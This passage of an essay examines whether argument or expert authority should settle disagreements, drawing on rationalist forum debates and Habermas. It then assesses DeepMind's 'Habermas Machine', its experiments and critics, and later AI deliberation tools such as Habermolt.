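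An argument screens off an expert's authority only for people who can judge the argument, as the invented numbers from earlier illustrate. Suppose a listener can't tell good arguments from merely clever ones, so the case for a claim sounds good to him 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A convincing case then leaves his confidence in the claim at 50%, where it started, but the expert's endorsement would still raise it to 74%.

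Alexander's listener poses a difficulty for the unforced force of the better argument. Like the woman outside the closed shop, he has no counterargument, yet he is right not to believe Velikovsky. Habermas could reply that the listener can give a reason for his disbelief, which is that arguments of this sort have fooled him before. But that reason is about the listener, and Velikovsky can't refute it by arguing better.

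Gregory Lewis went further in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that people should generally adopt the view that experts hold, even when their own reasoning points elsewhere, because they have no special grounds for thinking their reasoning more accurate than everyone else's. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argued instead that experts can stay wrong when nobody gains by correcting them. His main example was the Bank of Japan. After reading economics bloggers, he had decided that its policy was costing trillions of dollars, and he reported that growth improved after the bank changed course. One success that he chose himself is weak evidence for overruling experts in general, though he is surely right that experts have incentives too.

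If everyone deferred, nobody would supply the arguments that experts need to hear. Lewis's sensible remedy was for people to keep track of two opinions, the one their own reasoning supports and the one they hold after taking everyone else's into account. They can then share the first in discussion and act on the second.

### Should people who argue aim to agree?

Sabien's fifth guideline is to "aim for convergence on truth" and to treat others as if they were doing the same. Zack M. Davis objected in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* (2023) that "convergence" adds nothing useful to "truth". He compared debate to a prediction market, where people bet on an event by buying shares that pay out if they are right. If the market price implies an 85% chance of rain, a trader who thinks the chance is 80% can pay 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, which she values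 at 20 cents. She hopes to profit from other people's mistakes, and if she is right, her trade makes the market's forecast more accurate.

Davis thought good debates work in much the same way, because people win esteem by proving each other wrong. He saw no need to ask whether an opponent was cooperative, since he could judge the arguments on their merits. In the comments, he said he was more worried about groups that congratulate themselves on seeking truth together and shut out critics for being uncharitable.

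The LessWrong user gjm replied in *On "aiming for convergence on truth"* that Sabien had never made agreement the goal, and that two people who try to learn from and teach each other will probably end up closer in their views. He also described two people arguing about theoretical physics before an audience that knows less than they do. One does the calculation carefully, the other gives a smooth explanation that the audience thinks it understands, and the audience thinks more highly of the second.

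This example seems to me too important for Davis's account to leave out.

Traders find out on Saturday whether it rained, but Davis himself noted that most intellectual disputes have no set date when the answer becomes known. When a reader pointed out that traders also profit by keeping what they know secret, he agreed that this was an important difference.

In *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, Davis also doubted that there is one rationalist way to argue, just as physicists have no special kind of motor. A reader replied that every motor obeys the laws of physics, but many discussions don't lead anyone toward the truth. Both can be right, since a courtroom and a friendly conversation may each uncover facts that the other would miss.

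Davis, Sabien and gjm differ, but all three treat agreement as a by-product. Everyone on the forum could agree that it will rain and still be wrong. The later Habermas accepted that agreement doesn't settle what is true about facts, but he gave it a larger role in morality. Under his discourse principle (D), a norm is valid partly because everyone affected could agree to it.

Effective altruists often treat moral agreement as something to predict. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people will come to share an accurate view of what is good. It finds two grounds for optimism unconvincing: people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, and much of their moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. On the essay's approach, people could all agree on a moral view and still be mistaken, whereas Habermas would ask whether they had agreed freely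 and with everyone affected taking part.

### Who has to be heard

Habermas's rules let anyone who can speak take part. Sabien expects good discussion to take effort, and when people say they would never comment under his guidelines, he often answers "correct, thank you". Davis likewise thinks most people should stay out of most discussions because they have nothing new to add. This is reasonable for a forum meant to produce accurate beliefs, because a thousand people repeating the same point add little evidence and make new points harder to find.

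But LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum use readers' votes to help decide which comments are worth reading, and votes from users with high reputation scores can count for more. This may well reward good judgement, but it also gives established members more say over which arguments other people see, before those people can judge the arguments on their merits, regardless of who wrote them.

Effective altruists do try to count the interests of people who are absent from the discussion, and of animals and future generations, who could never join it. Habermas's theory has trouble with those who can't take part, but where the people affected can speak, it requires more than the rationalist norms do. Two forum members could use double crux to decide whether a charity should hand out cash or mosquito nets, and they might correctly work out which saves more lives. They could do this without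 asking the families who would receive the help and still follow all of Sabien's guidelines. Under (D), they would also need to know whether those families could accept the choice, and the families might raise something that neither member had thought to look up.

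## Does the Habermas Machine put the ideal into practice?

In October 2024, researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind published a system of language models that drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine and credited Habermas with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

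Habermas had not approved the name. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for publicity. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. The critic Alex Ross, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2* (2026), wrote that the scheme "horrified" him. Still, a system can serve Habermas's ideal without his support.

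### From five opinions to one statement

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to each other. Each gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and has five minutes to write a short opinion in private. Most people give a reason for their position. A language model then drafts 16 statements that the group might accept. A smaller model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and counts them using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting.

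The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every rival wins. (If none does, the method compares chains of victories.) As an invented example, suppose five hospital doctors disagree about night shifts and the machine has drafted only three statements. Statement A gives all the nights to the juniors, C gives them to the consultants, and B shares them out. The reward model predicts these rankings:

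| Doctors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

B beats A by three votes to two, because the last three doctors in the table rank it above A. It beats C by the same margin, so B wins, although only one doctor ranks it first, while two rank A first and two rank C first.

Sharing the nights may well be the fairest rota, but B would also have won with a poor argument for it if the predicted rankings had been the same. The procedure selects statements by predicted endorsement and doesn't measure the quality of their arguments. A good reason helps a statement only if it leads the reward model to predict that somebody will rank the statement higher.

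Argument quality does play a part in the machine's training. Participants in earlier rounds rated how good the argument in each statement was, whether or not they agreed with it. The researchers trained the drafting model on highly rated statements and also used the ratings to train the reward model. But the ratings only record how good an argument looked to people who could not question anyone about it.

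Participants don't see the predicted votes. The machine repeats the procedure to produce several winning statements, and the participants rank these themselves. Each then writes a private critique of the group's favorite. The machine uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

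### What the experiments found

The 2023 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Both of the machine's models were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. But a newer model is not automatically better at this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was larger and newer but had no special training for it, did worse than the Chinchilla version.

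Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups to act as mediator, and compared these mediators' statements with the machine's. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional.

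The researchers also measured how divided the groups were before and after. If four members of a group agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the group's agreement score is 80 minus 20, or 60. The average score rose by about eight points in groups that used the machine. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement, and their groups became no less divided.

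Minority opinions got at least proportional weight in the group statements. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Where group members disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% after the critiques. They think this rose because the initial statement tends to please the majority, which leads the minority to criticize it. Even so, more people moved toward the majority's position than away from it.

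Giving opinions proportional weight is a sensible way to summarize them, but it is not how the better argument wins. If a student was the only one in her group to solve the Linda puzzle, a mediator that weighted opinions this way would have first drafted a statement favoring the wrong answer. She could have put her proof in a critique, but she would have had to rely on the machine to pass it on to the others.

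Most participants had come from an online platform, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and agreement within groups rose as before. There was some evidence that the groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but these participants did not.

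### Why did people change their minds?

The control experiment suggests that seeing each other's opinions is not enough to move people toward agreement. But the control group also wrote no critiques and never saw a statement their group had chosen. Such a statement gives reasons and also shows each person what the others would accept. Someone who moves toward it may have found the reasons convincing or may just want to be closer to the group.

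Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved toward the majority because they had read more statements on its side, and found no such relationship. This makes it less likely that repetition caused the shift, but it doesn't show that reasons did. A study could test this by giving some groups a statement with the same position but with the reasons removed or replaced by bad ones, much like the control that Trouche and colleagues ran with the Linda puzzle. If people moved just as far, the reasons were not what moved them. None of the seven experiments in the 2024 paper included this control.

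It is also unclear how much the convergence depends on the machine. An exploratory analysis found that groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won. Participants themselves said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

### Safe to object, but nobody to argue with

With the Habermas Machine, the juniors who kept quiet in front of the chief physician could have objected in private. Nobody could have interrupted them or judged them by their accents, and the system would have given the chief's predicted ranking no more weight than anyone else's. In a department of five, the chief might still guess who had written what. But private writing and equal votes deal with much of what went wrong on the mock juries.

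In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team examine how fair the machine is. They point out that votes have equal weight only if the reward model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. Language models may do worse with people who write non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Young's complaint about who sounds reasonable therefore applies to the machine too, and the problem would be harder to notice because the speaker could not see a listener's reaction. The team suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. This seems a good idea, though correcting predictions about 16 drafts would take longer than writing the original opinion.

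The machine does worse on the exchange of reasons. The junior who doubted the consultant's claim about night shifts could say so in a critique, but she couldn't ask him to back it up, and he would have no duty to answer. The machine doesn't check facts either. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the original design "prioritized the fair aggregation of opinions over an evaluation of their substance". They propose adding an AI that supplies reliable information or helps people state their views, but warn that it could also manipulate people.

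Technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's BLOG@CACM, that using the Habermas Machine isn't deliberation. He compares the participants to people in separate pods who each talk only to the machine. He thinks people come to understand each other's values by disagreeing in person. He also criticizes the study for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

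The designers concede that private mediation gives people less chance to build trust and empathy. They also cite surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure. That partly addresses Sætra's concern, but participants can learn what other people think without having to answer them. Sætra also worries that if people regard a machine as neutral, they may question its statements less than a person's. This bears directly on the norm, because the machine would then have a kind of status of its own.

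The political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández makes a related objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). Participants step in only four times, twice to write and twice to rank, and the machine does everything in between. He thinks the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for the statement that satisfies them best, whereas deliberation should help people decide what to prefer. The reported changes of mind show that preferences didn't stay fixed, but he is right that participants never had to defend them to each other.

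Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants had no say in what they discussed. A language model produced the questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since Habermas's rules let participants challenge how an issue is framed. But he acknowledges that a group could use the same machine on its own questions.

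His charge that the machine follows a utilitarian logic better fits an earlier version, from 2022, which could add up how strongly each person was likely to agree with a statement. The 2024 machine compares only rankings. Its designers explain that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is questionable and may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings don't completely remove the problem. The machine relies on people to write what they really think, and someone who uses it repeatedly may learn to slant an opinion to get the statement they want. Habermas would call this strategic action, and the other participants would be unlikely to notice it.

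### Is agreement the goal?

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse, not as the end toward which deliberation should be structured. Palomo Hernández interprets Habermas similarly, and points to a 2022 article in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this interpretation, people must be open to agreeing, but a discussion that ends in disagreement hasn't failed.

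This goes too far as an account of what people are trying to do when they argue. Discourse, in Habermas's sense, aims at agreement based on reasons, and a doctor who defends a rota as fair wants her colleagues to accept that it is. But the organizer of the meeting need not share her aim. If the hospital paid a bonus for every meeting that ended in agreement, more junior doctors would say "fine by me", and their agreement would mean less. Volpe is right about the organizer, and the machine does the organizer's job. Its designers trained it to find statements that people would endorse, and they counted convergence as a success. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* complains that this settled whether democracy's goal is consensus before anyone logged on.

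The designers' goal is more modest than this suggests. By "common ground" they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can also say that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, and the designers describe the statements as proposals that people may reject. This largely answers Palomo Hernández's claim that the design leaves no room for a discussion to end in disagreement. It also makes the machine less Habermasian, because a group can endorse a statement without reaching a rationally motivated consensus. Someone may endorse it because it summarizes the dispute fairly, or because she can live with it, without being convinced of anything.

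### Systems that keep people talking

Some later systems leave the arguing to people. *Agora* (2026) uses AI characters based on real people's voices to teach users how to find consensus, instead of writing the consensus for them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought an issue through with an AI before they discussed it with each other. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank more during discussion than in either comparison condition. People's overall change of opinion did not differ between conditions, which suggests that the AI had not steered them. This design is closer to the norm than the Habermas Machine, because participants still have to answer one another.

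Adding an AI to a live conversation doesn't necessarily change much. In one of the studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. Their average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with one. AI may also keep some people away, in which case the group won't hear their objections. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

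### When software deliberates for people

The Habermas Machine's designers hope to include far more people. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would first find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. They admit that statements acceptable to so many people might have very little substance. Everyone would still have to read, write and come back for the next round.

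In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this burden with a public website of the same name, where an AI agent acts on each user's behalf. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks for open debates and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the agents' rankings. The user may not know that the debate exists. When somebody adds a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent that made the ranking returns, so a statement can receive votes from agents that have not yet processed it.

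By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes alone began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that these opinions reflected the language model's own assumptions rather than the users' views. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but 36 identical openings are unlikely to be a coincidence.

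Users can correct what an agent has written for them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what the agent wrote, or they may never have checked it. When a user does revise an opinion, the site can't distinguish a correction of the agent's error from a change of mind. This difference is crucial for Habermas's norm, because an argument can have convinced the user only if she changed her mind.

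Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through an exchange of reasons, and that Habermolt leaves most of this exchange to the agents. They consider it an open question whether the people behind the agents change their preferences at all. The idea is spreading nonetheless. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), for example, applies work on AI representatives to questions of AI safety.

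Better agents would not remove the difficulty. Low and colleagues describe earlier research that sets a demanding standard for a digital representative. The group must reach the same result as it would have if the person had taken part herself. Suppose a junior doctor's agent meets this standard by processing the figures on night-time emergencies and accepting the rota, exactly as she would have done. The agent's prediction is correct, but the argument has not yet persuaded her, because she has not heard it. She finds out about the rota when her first night shift appears on it, and she has to ask someone why.
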